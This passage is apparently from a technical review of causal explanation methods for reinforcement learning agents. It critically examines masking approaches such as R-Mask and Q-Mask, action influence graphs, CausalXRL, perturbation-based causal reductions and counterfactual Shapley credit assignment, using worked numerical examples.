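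The method builds on reward decomposition, so it treats the reward as a sum of $K$ sub-rewards. Gopher has two: 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. An encoder network $\psi$ turns the picture into a map of features. For each sub-reward $i$, a mask network $m^i$ then weights every feature, and the product is the causal factor for that sub-reward:

$$\bar\alpha^i = m^i(s) \odot \psi(s).$$

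A mask drawn over the screen looks like a saliency map. In Gopher, one mask would ideally cover the farmer and the gopher, and the other would cover the ground. When the sub-rewards are unknown, the masks have no labels, so a person has to look at the results and decide which is which.

### The Fourier step

The first training objective is meant to make the encoder ignore $\beta$. It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The phases carry most of the information about shapes, and the amplitudes carry lower-level properties such as contrast. The step works as follows:

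1. Take the current frame $s$, and pick a random frame $s'$ from a set in which somebody has erased the score.
2. Mix their amplitudes, $\hat A = (1-\lambda)A(s) + \lambda A(s')$, where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum.
3. Combine $\hat A$ with the phases of $s$ and transform the result back into a picture, $s^{\text{inter}}$.
4. Adjust the encoder to increase the cosine similarity between $\psi(s)$ and $\psi(s^{\text{inter}})$.

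The procedure, which Lu and colleagues describe as an intervention on $\beta$, is imprecise. In an invented strip of four pixels, $(2, 0, 0, 1)$, the 2 is the farmer and the 1 is the score. Even when $s'$ is the same strip without the score, $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, and $\lambda = 1$, the procedure produces $(1.89, -0.45, 0.11, 0.45)$. The score is fainter but remains because the phases of the original frame still encode it, and the empty pixel next to the farmer has changed almost as much as the score. In practice, $s'$ also comes from another moment of the game, so its amplitudes differ for reasons unrelated to the score.

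Anyone who can erase the score to make $s'$ could instead compare each frame with a copy in which only the score is blank, which would be much closer to $do(\beta)$. The objective also has a trivial solution, since an encoder that gives the same output for every frame has perfect cosine similarity, so something else has to keep useful information in the features.

### Sufficiency, sparsity and orthogonality

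Three more objectives shape the masks. For sufficiency, the masked features must contain enough information to predict the reward. A network $R_\theta$ predicts each sub-reward from its own factor and the action, and training reduces the error in the total:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\| \sum_i R_\theta(\bar\alpha^i, a) - r \Big\|_2.$$

For sparsity, each mask should discard as much of the picture as it can. Lu and colleagues express this as a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the full state that remains for somebody who has only the factor:

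$$\max \sum_i H(s \mid \bar\alpha^i).$$

Because $\bar\alpha^i$ is computed from $s$, this entropy equals $H(s) - H(\bar\alpha^i)$, so maximising it means minimising the factor's entropy. The entropy of images is hard to estimate, so Lu and colleagues use a shortcut from *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Multiplying a continuous variable by a constant $c$ changes its entropy by $\log|c|$, so smaller mask weights give a lower entropy. The loss becomes the logarithm of the total mask weight, and Lu and colleagues add the total weight as a second penalty.

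This shortcut can make the masks misleading, because a faint region may matter as much as a bright one. Multiplying a feature by 0.01 destroys no information, since a later layer can multiply it by 100. Only a weight of exactly zero removes the feature, so Lin and colleagues count a feature as required whenever its weight stays above zero.

For orthogonality, the factors should contain as little information about each other as possible, measured by their mutual information $I$:

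$$\min \sum_{i \neq j} I(\bar\alpha^i; \bar\alpha^j).$$

Some objective of this kind is necessary when only the total reward is known, because infinitely many splits add up to the same total. Lin and colleagues list several useless splits: each part could be half the reward, one part could be the whole reward and the other zero, or one part could be $r + f$ and the other $-f$, where $f$ is any function of the agent's position.

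### R-Mask and Q-Mask

Lu and colleagues train two versions. In R-Mask, the agent receives only the total reward. The reward predictors receive masked features, and their predicted sub-rewards serve as the training signal for a separate Q-function per sub-reward. These Q-functions receive the full state. In Q-Mask, the game supplies the true sub-rewards, so no reward predictor is needed, and each Q-function receives only its own factor. With $\eta$ as the step size,

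$$Q^i(\bar\alpha^i_t, a_t) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q^i(\bar\alpha^i_t, a_t) + \eta\,\big[r^i_t + \gamma\, Q^i(\bar\alpha^i_{t+1}, a^*)\big],$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest total value in the next state.

In Q-Mask, a feature that every mask gives zero weight can't enter the Q-functions directly. It could still influence them indirectly, because each mask is computed from the whole picture and its shape could encode something about an object it hides. R-Mask doesn't restrict its agent this way. Its masks mark what a reward predictor needs, and the agent trained alongside the predictor may use anything on the screen, including the score. The arrow from $\alpha$ alone to the action is therefore built into Q-Mask but is only a hypothesis about R-Mask's agent.

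R-Mask's masks also explain the next reward rather than a value estimate. In MsPacman, a dot earns 0.25, an energy pill 1, and a ghost 5, but Pacman can eat ghosts only after a pill. Suppose he is about to reach a pill and will eat a ghost three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the ghost adds $0.95^3 \times 5 \approx 4.3$ to the present value. But the ghost reward at the next step is zero with or without the pill, so a mask could hide the pill and still be sufficient for predicting that reward.

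### The scoreboard in Gopher

The 2024 experiments began with an agent that used ordinary reward decomposition and also learned to predict each sub-reward. It scored 7.6% lower than it did without the predictors. Lu and colleagues then used GradCAM, a gradient-based method, to draw saliency maps for a moment when the farmer had just filled a hole. The map for the Q-value of hole-filling highlighted the scoreboard, while the map for the predicted reward highlighted the farmer and the ground on the left, which were relevant, though the map marked them imprecisely.

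Lu and colleagues call the first map a causal fallacy, because the reward changes the score, not the other way round. They suggest that a Q-value distorts the causal structure because it compresses many future steps into one number, whereas a predicted reward concerns a single step.

But the map may have been accurate about the network. When the score has just risen, the farmer has filled a hole, so there is one fewer hole left to earn points from. A Q-network could use the risen score, an effect of a past reward, as evidence about future rewards. If it does, covering the score display would change its estimate, which an engineer would want to know. The engineer could find out by covering the display and measuring the Q-value, but not from the reward map, which explains a different output.

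R-Mask's masks in Gopher were more convincing than these maps. They covered the farmer, the gopher and the ground. A comparable agent without masks, also trained on the total reward alone, focused on irrelevant objects such as a passing bird. In one state where the farmer earned both rewards at once, R-Mask predicted 0.827 and 0.199, close to the true 0.8 and 0.15. Q-Mask's masks included more irrelevant objects. Lu and colleagues suspect that training on Q-values led the agent to associate its rewards with changes in the displayed score. Q-Mask also uses the Fourier step, so if they are right, that step failed at its main task.

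Inferring the agent's motives from the masks is less secure. In one state, the agent moved left instead of moving left and striking. The gopher component favoured this by 0.396, and the hole component counted against it by 0.047. Lu and colleagues infer that the agent was positioning itself to earn both rewards with a later blow. The Q-values support the claim that the gopher reward was behind the choice, but the rest is a story that fits the pictures. Lu and colleagues object to saliency maps because people make up such stories after seeing them, a criticism that rests partly on tests in Breakout. They also acknowledge that some of their own conclusions are subjective. In the caption to one MsPacman example, they write both that Pacman moved down to evade a ghost and that he did so to collide with it for the reward.

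### Measuring the masks

Fidelity, a more objective test, is the share of states in which the agent chooses the same action from the masked features as from the full state. Measuring it for R-Mask is a causal experiment on the network, because the masked features replace the input of Q-functions that were trained without masks. Q-Mask has no fidelity score because its agent never receives a full state. The "Lite" versions leave out the sparsity and orthogonality objectives.

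| Game and method | Fidelity | Share of state kept | Orthogonality score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, R-Mask | 84.58% | 0.106 | 9.43 | 14.54 |
| Gopher, R-Mask Lite | 79.92% | 0.488 | 2.8 | 12.48 |
| Gopher, Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | −0.24 | 13.56 |
| Gopher, Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 5.63 | 12.17 |
| MsPacman, R-Mask | 65.75% | 0.435 | −8.449 | 27.86 |
| MsPacman, R-Mask Lite | 88.16% | 0.932 | 32.74 | 29.65 |
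| MsPacman, Q-Mask | – | 0.00034 | 27.42 | 19.75 |
| MsPacman, Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.826 | 41.06 | 29.94 |

R-Mask did well in Gopher, where it kept about a tenth of the state, against half for the Lite version, yet preserved more of the agent's full-state decisions. In MsPacman the extra objectives lowered fidelity from 88.16% to 65.75%, but the Lite version kept 93% of the state, and a mask that keeps everything has 100% fidelity by definition. A fairer comparison would use random masks that keep the same share of the state as R-Mask. Even so, R-Mask's masks changed about a third of the agent's decisions in MsPacman, so either they omit much of what those decisions depend on or the masked inputs are too unfamiliar for the agent to handle.

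Q-Mask's sparsity was inconsistent across games. In Gopher, the masks were larger with the objective meant to shrink them than without it. In MsPacman, the objective shrank the masks almost to zero, yet the agent still scored 19.75. Either a few features kept substantial weights, or many features passed through with tiny weights, which the entropy shortcut permits.

The orthogonality scores are unusable as evidence. Higher is better according to the table's caption, but lower is better according to the text and the appendix, where R-Mask Lite's score of 32.74 is taken as a sign that its masks resemble each other. Lower being better also fits the training objective. The confusion may come from the appendix's formula, which is meant to give the overlap of two masks but adds their sizes and subtracts the overlap, giving the total area they cover. As masks become more distinct, their overlap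 falls but this total rises. If each mask covers 10% of the state, identical masks overlap by 10% and cover 10% in total, while separate masks overlap by 0% and cover 20%. Neither quantity can be negative or close to 41, so the reported scores must measure something else. If lower is better, the orthogonality objective improved R-Mask's score in MsPacman but worsened it in Gopher.

### A grid with known answers

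Lu and colleagues also used a four-by-four grid where they knew which features caused each reward. The agent gets 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. The state consists of the coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. The ideal treasure mask hides the monster's coordinates, and the ideal monster mask hides the treasure's.

Over ten runs, Q-Mask's average deviation from the ideal masks was 0.507, and R-Mask's was 1.913. Lu and colleagues count a deviation below 1 as effective, and conclude that giving the agent masked states helps separate the factors. However, Q-Mask, unlike R-Mask, also received the true sub-rewards, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

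R-Mask's predictions show what it got wrong. In one state, the treasure was to the agent's right and the monster to its left:

| Move | True treasure reward | Predicted | True monster reward | Predicted | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 2.288 | 0 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Down | 0 | 0.280 | 0 | −0.262 | 0.018 |
| Left | 0 | 0.287 | −2 | −2.189 | −1.902 |
| Up | 0 | 0.312 | 0 | −0.295 | 0.017 |

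The totals are nearly right, but every treasure prediction is about 0.3 too high and every monster prediction is 0.2 to 0.3 too low. This is the $r + f$ and $-f$ problem, with an $f$ of about 0.3. The prediction loss hardly penalises the error because it depends only on the total.

Learning without sub-rewards can still succeed. Lin and colleagues had solved almost the same task in 2020 using only the total reward. Their masks applied the same weights in every state and converged to the ideal masks. When the agent reached the treasure and the monster at once, the total reward was zero, but the network still predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster.

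The ideal masks suit rewards but can hide causes of values. Suppose the treasure is two squares to the agent's right and the monster, which stays put, is on the square between them. Without the monster, the treasure is two moves away and worth $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$. With it, the best route takes four moves and the treasure is worth $0.95^3 \times 2 \approx 1.71$. The monster's position affects the treasure component of the value, so a mask that hides it removes a real cause. Q-Mask's agent averaged a return of 1.97, compared with 2 for R-Mask's. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower return to the difficulty of learning masks and values together, but the missing information may have contributed.

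### What makes the factors causal

The Fourier step is the only one of the four objectives that imitates an intervention. Sufficiency is ordinary prediction, and sparsity and orthogonality measure statistical information. In the earlier irrigation example, the display matches the soil sensor. If the reward is twice the soil moisture, a mask that keeps only the soil reading and one that keeps only the display both predict the reward perfectly. Both keep one feature, so the objectives cannot distinguish them, although only the soil affects the crop.

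The Fourier step could break the tie only if someone already knew the display was irrelevant and supplied states without it. In Atari, Lu and colleagues used their knowledge of the games to classify the score as non-causal. They did not classify the flying bird in Gopher this way, so only the sparsity objective discouraged R-Mask from using it.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) raises the same objection to selecting features by mutual information. A distraction that shares a cause with the agent's actions can rank highly even though the actions do not influence it. The paper proposes comparing what happens to each observed variable under interventions on the action. In the irrigation example, this would exclude a sensor that only follows the time of day at which the agent tends to water. It would also exclude rain, which matters to the crop but which the agent can't influence. It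 would not distinguish the soil from the display, because watering changes both.

The method also assumes several sub-rewards that depend on different parts of the state. In MsPacman, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, because the player can earn a ghost reward only after eating a pill. This breaks the assumption that each sub-reward has its own separate causes. Lu and colleagues describe it as a violation of additivity, although the points still add up. The mask for dots was rarely compact, because dots are scattered across the maze, and predictions of their small reward were inaccurate. Lu and colleagues leave tasks with a single reward to future work. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) examines the theoretical question of whether any data could single out the factors relevant to particular tasks.

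### Newer ways to separate relevant from irrelevant parts

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 separate reward-relevant parts of the state more directly, mostly to train better agents. In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a causal discovery algorithm to estimate which state variables influence the reward. They then swap the remaining variables between recorded transitions to create extra training data. In 39 control tasks, their agents consistently outperformed existing methods. The swap is safe only if the swapped variables also have no effect on the variables that influence the reward. For example, if the reward depends on soil moisture but not directly on rain, moving rain from a wet day's record into a dry day's record creates a day on which it rained and the soil stayed dry.

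*Masked IRL* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward function from demonstrations and language. Its masks mark relevant state elements with $m^{(j)} = 1$ and irrelevant ones with 0. Instead of deleting an irrelevant element, training adds random noise to it and penalises any change in the learned reward:

$$\sum_j \big(1 - m^{(j)}\big)\,\big|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)}) - r_\theta(s)\,\big|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise in element $j$. This trains the network directly to be insensitive to that input, which small mask weights do not achieve. It also limits the damage from a wrong mask, because the element remains available. As with the scoreboard, though, the knowledge of what is irrelevant has to come from outside, here from language.

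*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas et al., 2026) divides the internal representation of a pretrained world model, a network that predicts future video frames, into four groups, according to whether the agent can control something and whether it is relevant to the reward. Only the controllable groups receive the action, and the reward predictor receives only the reward-relevant groups. To test the division, Jha and colleagues rendered each of two tasks twice, with different backgrounds but the same simulator states, actions and rewards. In the two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the representation fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in corresponding parts of the original representation.

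About a quarter of an irrelevant change still reached the groups that should be unaffected by it. Jha and colleagues did not test whether relevant content also leaks into the irrelevant groups, and their training does not penalise such leakage. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1, planning improved from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on altered versions of them. Planning failed in new environments. The planner scores its options with a separate reward predictor that receives all four groups, so the reward-relevant groups do not fully explain its choices.

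*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem of rewards that arrive later by requiring a compressed state to predict both the reward and the next compressed state. In MsPacman, such a state would have to include the energy pill, because the pill determines whether ghosts are edible in the next state, which affects a later reward. Limiting the size of the compressed state removes information that helps predict neither. The method achieved the best results so far on a standard set of control tasks with distracting backgrounds. It shows that an agent can ignore distractions, but a user can't tell what the agent relies on because the compressed states have no named parts.

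### Building an explainable agent or explaining an existing one

Q-Mask creates a new agent whose design limits what it can use, and other researchers have continued in this direction. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) built an attention mask into an Atari agent and evaluated it on 57 games, aiming in particular to align the mask with the objects on the screen. *DeGuV* (2025) uses the Q-learning error to train a mask that hides distracting pixels, because the optimal Q-values do not depend on distractions. Hiding distractions is therefore harmless, but a network could also reach the optimal values without hiding anything, so a low error doesn't prove that the mask is right.

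None of this helps somebody who already has a trained agent. Retraining it with masks produces a different agent, which may use different features and play worse. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, make this objection to attention that is trained alongside an agent. Their method, VisionMask, leaves the agent's weights frozen and trains a second network to draw one mask for each possible action. It fills the hidden pixels with the game's background. Training rewards masks with three properties:

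- The pixels under the chosen action's mask lead the agent to choose that action, and the masks for other actions do not.
- The pixels outside the mask leave the agent with no preference among actions.
- The mask covers only a small part of the screen.

In MsPacman, the agent chose its original action in 98.7% of cases when given VisionMask's masked picture, compared with 46.1% for maps from the blurring method and 42.4% for SARFA's. VisionMask was trained for this test and the other two were not, and an earlier method that also learns its masks reached 97.6%. The 98.7% is not comparable with R-Mask's 65.75%, because the agents and the masking procedures differ. High agreement shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce the action, but not that the agent relied on them when it had the whole screen, since several different sets of pixels might be enough. VisionMask also explains the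 agent's choice of action, not its value estimate.

A third option is to have people name the variables first. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that people still have to group, prune and align automatically discovered concepts. For a trained agent in the strategy game MicroRTS, they replaced a state of 6,912 numbers with expert-chosen counts, such as the number of enemy barracks. For every pair of counts, they used recorded games to estimate how one affects the next change in the other, holding the remaining counts fixed, and drew an arrow if the estimate's 95% interval excluded zero. The graph is readable from the start, but it assumes that the counts include every common cause. The counts omit positions, for example, so if enemies near the base lead the agent to build fighters and also kill its workers, the graph could show an arrow from building fighters to losing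 workers.

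## Tracing a value estimate through the consequences of an action

Some causal methods explain a value estimate by laying out the consequences it predicts, rather than by scoring features. They show the path from an action, through the variables it changes, to the reward. When the delivery robot recharges, for example, the path runs from recharging to a full battery to ten delivered parcels.

### Graphs with actions on the arrows

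*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposed the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. A variable can therefore have several equations, one for each action that affects it. The paper's main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and has four actions, which are building supply depots, building barracks, training fighting units and attacking. The number of allied units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains units. The reward variables are the enemy units and buildings that the agent destroys by attacking.

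A person draws the arrows. Regression then fits the equations to recorded steps while the agent is still training, and each step updates only the equations for the action that the agent took. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a user wants to know why it didn't build barracks. The answer takes four steps:

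1. Start at the variable that the chosen action changes, and follow the arrows to the reward. Supply depots lead to allied units, which lead to destroyed units and buildings.
2. Do the same for the rejected action. Barracks also lead to allied units, and from there to the same rewards.
3. Use the fitted equations to find the conditions under which barracks would have been the choice. Here the only difference is that there would be 3 supply depots.
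4. Keep the values that differ, 1 depot and 3 depots, and put the variable and the rewards into a sentence template.

The resulting explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. Answering a plain "why" question takes only the first step. If the chain is long, the method keeps only its first and last links.

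A user can learn from this answer what supply depots are for, but it doesn't compare values. In Madumal and colleagues' example, both chains end with the same 10 units and 7 buildings, so the numbers don't show that depots are better than barracks. The words "more desirable" come from the template. The agent's Q-values would show how large the preference was, but the method doesn't use them. The figure of 3 depots may also reflect what the agent usually has at that stage rather than what would be best, because the equations are regressions on the agent's own games.

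Madumal and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the agent's next action. They applied every equation to the current state, found the variable with the largest predicted change, and predicted the action labelled on that variable's arrow. With equations fitted by linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 83.8% in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 68.4% in Lunar Lander. The method assumes that the agent takes whichever action has the biggest effect, which they describe as an approximation.

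### Do the chains help people?

In the same 2020 work, 120 people recruited online watched clips of the StarCraft II agent, with 30 in each of four conditions. The first group could ask "why" and "why not" questions and got answers from the causal model, along with the relevant part of the graph. The second group got a more detailed version of the same graph. The third group got explanations that named a relevant variable the action was likely to increase, but without a causal chain. The fourth group got no explanations. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction.

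The mean scores out of 16 were 10.90 for the causal explanations, 10.20 for the detailed version, 8.97 for relevant variables and 8.53 for no explanation. A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the last two groups had learned little that helped them predict.

| Comparison | Difference in mean score | Interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal – no explanation | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
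| Causal – relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal – no explanation | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal – relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |

Only the simpler causal explanations gave a significant improvement, and the intervals include both large and very small effects. On five-point scales, participants rated these explanations as more complete, more sufficient and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, by 0.74 to 1.01 points. Neither their ratings of how well they understood the agent nor any of their four ratings of trust differed significantly.

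The higher scores may reflect knowledge of the game's rules rather than of this particular agent. People can learn the rules from a graph in which units require depots and barracks, and anyone who knows the rules can better guess a sensible player's next move. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between scores and experience with StarCraft II, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they suggest that their version differed from the normal game, so experienced players may have had to learn its rules too.

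### Learning the graph from the agent's experience

Drawing the arrows by hand requires already knowing how the environment works. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead learn them with a statistical test. For each current variable and each variable at the next step, they test whether the first still helps to predict the second once all the other current variables are known. If it does, they draw an arrow from the first to the second. To build the world model, they then train one small network per next-step variable to predict it from only its causes.

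To find out which arrows matter for a particular action, they use attention, a mechanism that gives each input a weight. The action determines a vector $q$, each state variable has a learned vector $k_i$, and the weight of variable $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'}^\top q)}.$$

Suppose there are two causes, and the products $k_i^\top q$ are 2 and −2. The weights are then 0.87 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.12 belongs to the action itself. Removing weights below a threshold leaves a separate graph for each action, which gives an action influence model without anyone drawing it by hand. A cause with a small weight can still have a large influence, because the network multiplies the weight by another learned quantity that can be large. Yu and colleagues checked the result in a small environment designed to contain misleading correlations. Their method recovered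 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 90.0% for attention without the tests.

To explain an action, the method simulates several steps ahead with the agent's policy, joins the graphs for successive steps, and keeps every path that ends in a reward. In one example, a StarCraft II task, the agent earns 1 point for each new marine (a basic soldier). The agent builds supply depots, increasing their number from 7 to 11. After two steps the number of barracks has risen from 1 to 3, and after three steps to 6. After four steps there are 6 marines, for a reward of 6. The short form of the explanation is that building depots "would eventually cause" the increase in marines.

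That claim is stronger than the chain supports. Barracks require at least one depot, and the agent already had seven. The number of depots also limits the number of marines, but if seven were enough for six marines, the agent could have earned the same 6 points without the new depots. To find out, one has to replace the first action, simulate the later steps again and compare the rewards. Yu and colleagues define a contrastive explanation that does this, though their worked explanations of the depots don't include one. The comparison would also be closer to a value estimate, because the difference between the two simulated totals approximates the difference between two Q-values over those few steps.

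The learned graph for this task lacks an arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's exploration, since it had rarely tried building more workers. The graph is wrong about StarCraft II, but the error may help to explain the agent's behaviour, because the agent learned its policy from games simulated with this same model. If workers bring in no money in those games, the agent has little reason to build them. Agents trained on the sparse model performed almost as well as those trained on ordinary dense models. However, the policy is still a separate network and doesn't use the graph to choose actions.

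### CausalXRL's graph of unit counts

Zhang and colleagues object that arrows tied to single actions add little in games where one player commands many units. If attacking units damage the enemy's base, anybody watching can see it. Their CausalXRL graphs instead connect the expert-chosen counts in MicroRTS, such as workers, barracks and three kinds of fighting unit (Light, Heavy and Ranged) on the blue and red sides. For every ordered pair of counts, the algorithm estimates the effect of the first on the second:

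1. Rescale the counts so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and record how much each count changes by the next record.
2. Fit a set of Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that sums many small decision trees and gives a range of estimates. It predicts the change in the second count from the first count and all the others.
3. Compare the predictions with the first count set to 1 and to 0, and draw an arrow if the central 95% of the differences excludes zero.

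These steps produce one global graph for all the recorded games. Applying the same trees to a single game state gives a local graph with a strength on each arrow. A count whose effect is positive in some situations and negative in others may get no arrow in the global graph. Zhang and colleagues suggest clustering the estimates to recover such effects.

Step 2 leaves the present value of the second count out of the inputs, which can create a false arrow. A side with many Heavy units can lose more of them than a side with one. If blue Ranged units and red Heavy units tend to be numerous at the same time, the trees could indicate that Ranged units reduce the number of Heavy units even if the Ranged units never hit any. Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time among the inputs, which reduces this confounding but doesn't remove it.

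The choice of interval also changes the graph. Raising it from 90% to 95% removes five arrows, including the one from red barracks to red Heavy units, although only barracks can produce Heavy units. At 99%, the two arrows between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units disappear too. In their main example, Zhang and colleagues took these two arrows as a sign that the agent trades one kind of unit off against the other.

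They tested the local graphs by predicting the agent's actions from the variables with arrows into the action, weighted by the strengths of the arrows. The percentages of correct predictions were as follows:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

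CausalXRL did worse than the decision tree in the simplest environment and better in the other three. The advantage may have nothing to do with causation, because CausalXRL sums many trees, which usually predicts better than using a single tree. A more informative baseline would have been the same sum of regression trees, given every feature and no graph.

The human evidence comes from eight experts in real-time strategy games, who each answered questions about upcoming play with and without the local causal graph. All 8 answers were correct with the graph, compared with 4 of 8 without it, even though participants in that condition could look at Shapley-based scores and earlier game states. If we treat the answers as independent, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not design the study for statistical comparison.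 One sample question was which blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. The graph shows arrows from the number of enemy Heavy units, so participants could nearly look up the answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as "causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior" and don't claim to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations. On this view, a good graph predicts the agent's actions and their consequences, regardless of how the network computes those actions.

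### Perturbing the agent's actions

Another way to find causes is to disturb the agent and measure what happens. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random shift to every action of a trained policy and record the states, the actions and the total reward $Y$. They then compress a whole episode into a single number $Z$, the high-level cause, with the simple model

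$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}.$$

A second function, $\omega$, turns all the shifts in an episode into one change in $Z$. Training adjusts both functions until the simple model responds to the shifts roughly as the real system does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of torque early in an episode lowers the return by 2, and one extra unit late raises it by 1. If $\alpha = 1$, $\omega$ gives early shifts a weight of −2 and late shifts a weight of 1. Shifts of 0.5 early and 1 late cancel, so the model predicts no change in the average return. In the real method, the weights can vary with the size of the shift. A user can view both functions as heat maps, with time on one axis and a variable's value on the other.

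Kekić and colleagues applied this to two policies that swing a pendulum upright. The first policy did better when it swung the pendulum clockwise from the lower right than when it swung it anticlockwise from the lower left. This was surprising because the task is symmetric and the starting positions are uniformly random. Average rewards for the two groups of starts confirmed the difference. For the second policy, the map of shifts suggested more negative torque near the end of the episode. Recordings showed that this was because the policy often let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it through a full turn.

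They also examined a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. High returns were associated with drawing the arm back before the ball arrived and swinging forward when it did, and low returns with swinging too early. Balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the table's outer edge were harder to hit back. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this, since more passed above the racket than below it. The heat map alone can't show whether early swings lose points or whether the arm swings early mainly at difficult balls, because the random shifts changed the pressures in the arm's artificial muscles and did not set its position directly.

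Kekić and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an exact summary of this kind is unique apart from its scale and zero point. The proof requires the summary to be exact for shifts to every state variable as well as every action. In the pendulum and table-tennis experiments, the summaries were approximate and only the actions were shifted, so the proof doesn't cover them. The explanations are still useful because they point to faults an engineer can check. They explain the return the policy obtains, and a policy can fail on anticlockwise swings whether or not its value estimate predicts the failure.

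### Skill and luck in a return

A single return mixes the effects of the agent's choices with chance. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, separate the two by treating the actions in one recorded episode as the players in a Shapley calculation. For a set of actions $Z$, the value of the game is

$$f(Z) = Y - \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{Z}\big],$$

where $Y$ is the recorded return and $Y^Z$ is the return when a baseline policy chooses the actions in $Z$ again. The simulation reuses the recorded outcome of a step as long as it is in the recorded state and takes the recorded action. Once either differs, it draws new random outcomes.

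The paper's main test, SkillLuck, has a short version that we can work by hand. The agent makes two choices, so far at random, and this random policy is also the baseline. The first choice leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the right second choice gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss immediately gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the second choice has no effect.

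Suppose the agent took the skill branch and then chose correctly. If it makes only the first choice again, it lands on the skill branch half the time and earns 1, and on the luck branch half the time and averages 0.5, so the overall average is 0.75 and $f$ is 0.25. If it makes only the second choice again, or both choices, it averages 0.5 and $f$ is 0.5. The first choice therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first in the order and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.125. The second choice adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.375.

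| Episode | Return | Credit, first choice | Credit, second choice | Advantage, first choice | Advantage, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right choice | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Luck branch, coin pays | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Luck branch, coin doesn't pay | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages in the last two columns also give no credit to the useless second choice on the luck branch. But they give none to the first choice either, because both branches have a value of 0.5 for an agent that chooses at random. The counterfactual credit for entering the skill branch is positive in an episode where the agent then chose correctly.

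The table also shows that luck cancels out only on average. The first choice gets 0.25 after a winning toss, more than in the skilful episode, and −0.25 after a losing one. The timing of the toss also matters. If the coin came after the second choice, changing that choice would mean a new toss, because the method draws new outcomes whenever the action changes. The useless choice would then get about 0.19 after a win and −0.19 after a loss. Li and colleagues point out that any Markov decision process has a causal model with independent noise of this kind and the same best policy. Such a model is enough for training, but explaining a single episode requires knowing whether the coin would have landed the same way after a different choice, which the decision process doesn't determine.

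Credit also depends on the baseline. In DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. A random baseline spreads the credit almost evenly, since every step has to be right. If the baseline instead walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, picking up the key and opening the door still get credit, but the steps after the door get almost none because the baseline would have taken them too.

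Li and colleagues use these credits both to train agents and to explain them. In a 100-step SkillLuck task with noisy rewards, their agent succeeded more often than agents trained with ten other methods. Without the noise, several of those methods did as well or better. Re-simulating episodes also takes extra steps. In a second task, where they ran 16 re-simulations per recorded episode, their method needed fewer recorded episodes than the others but more simulation in total.

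### When the graph is right and the network is wrong

Each of these methods explains something related to a value estimate, such as the path to a reward, the return the agent obtained or the behaviour that followed, but none explains the number the value network produces.

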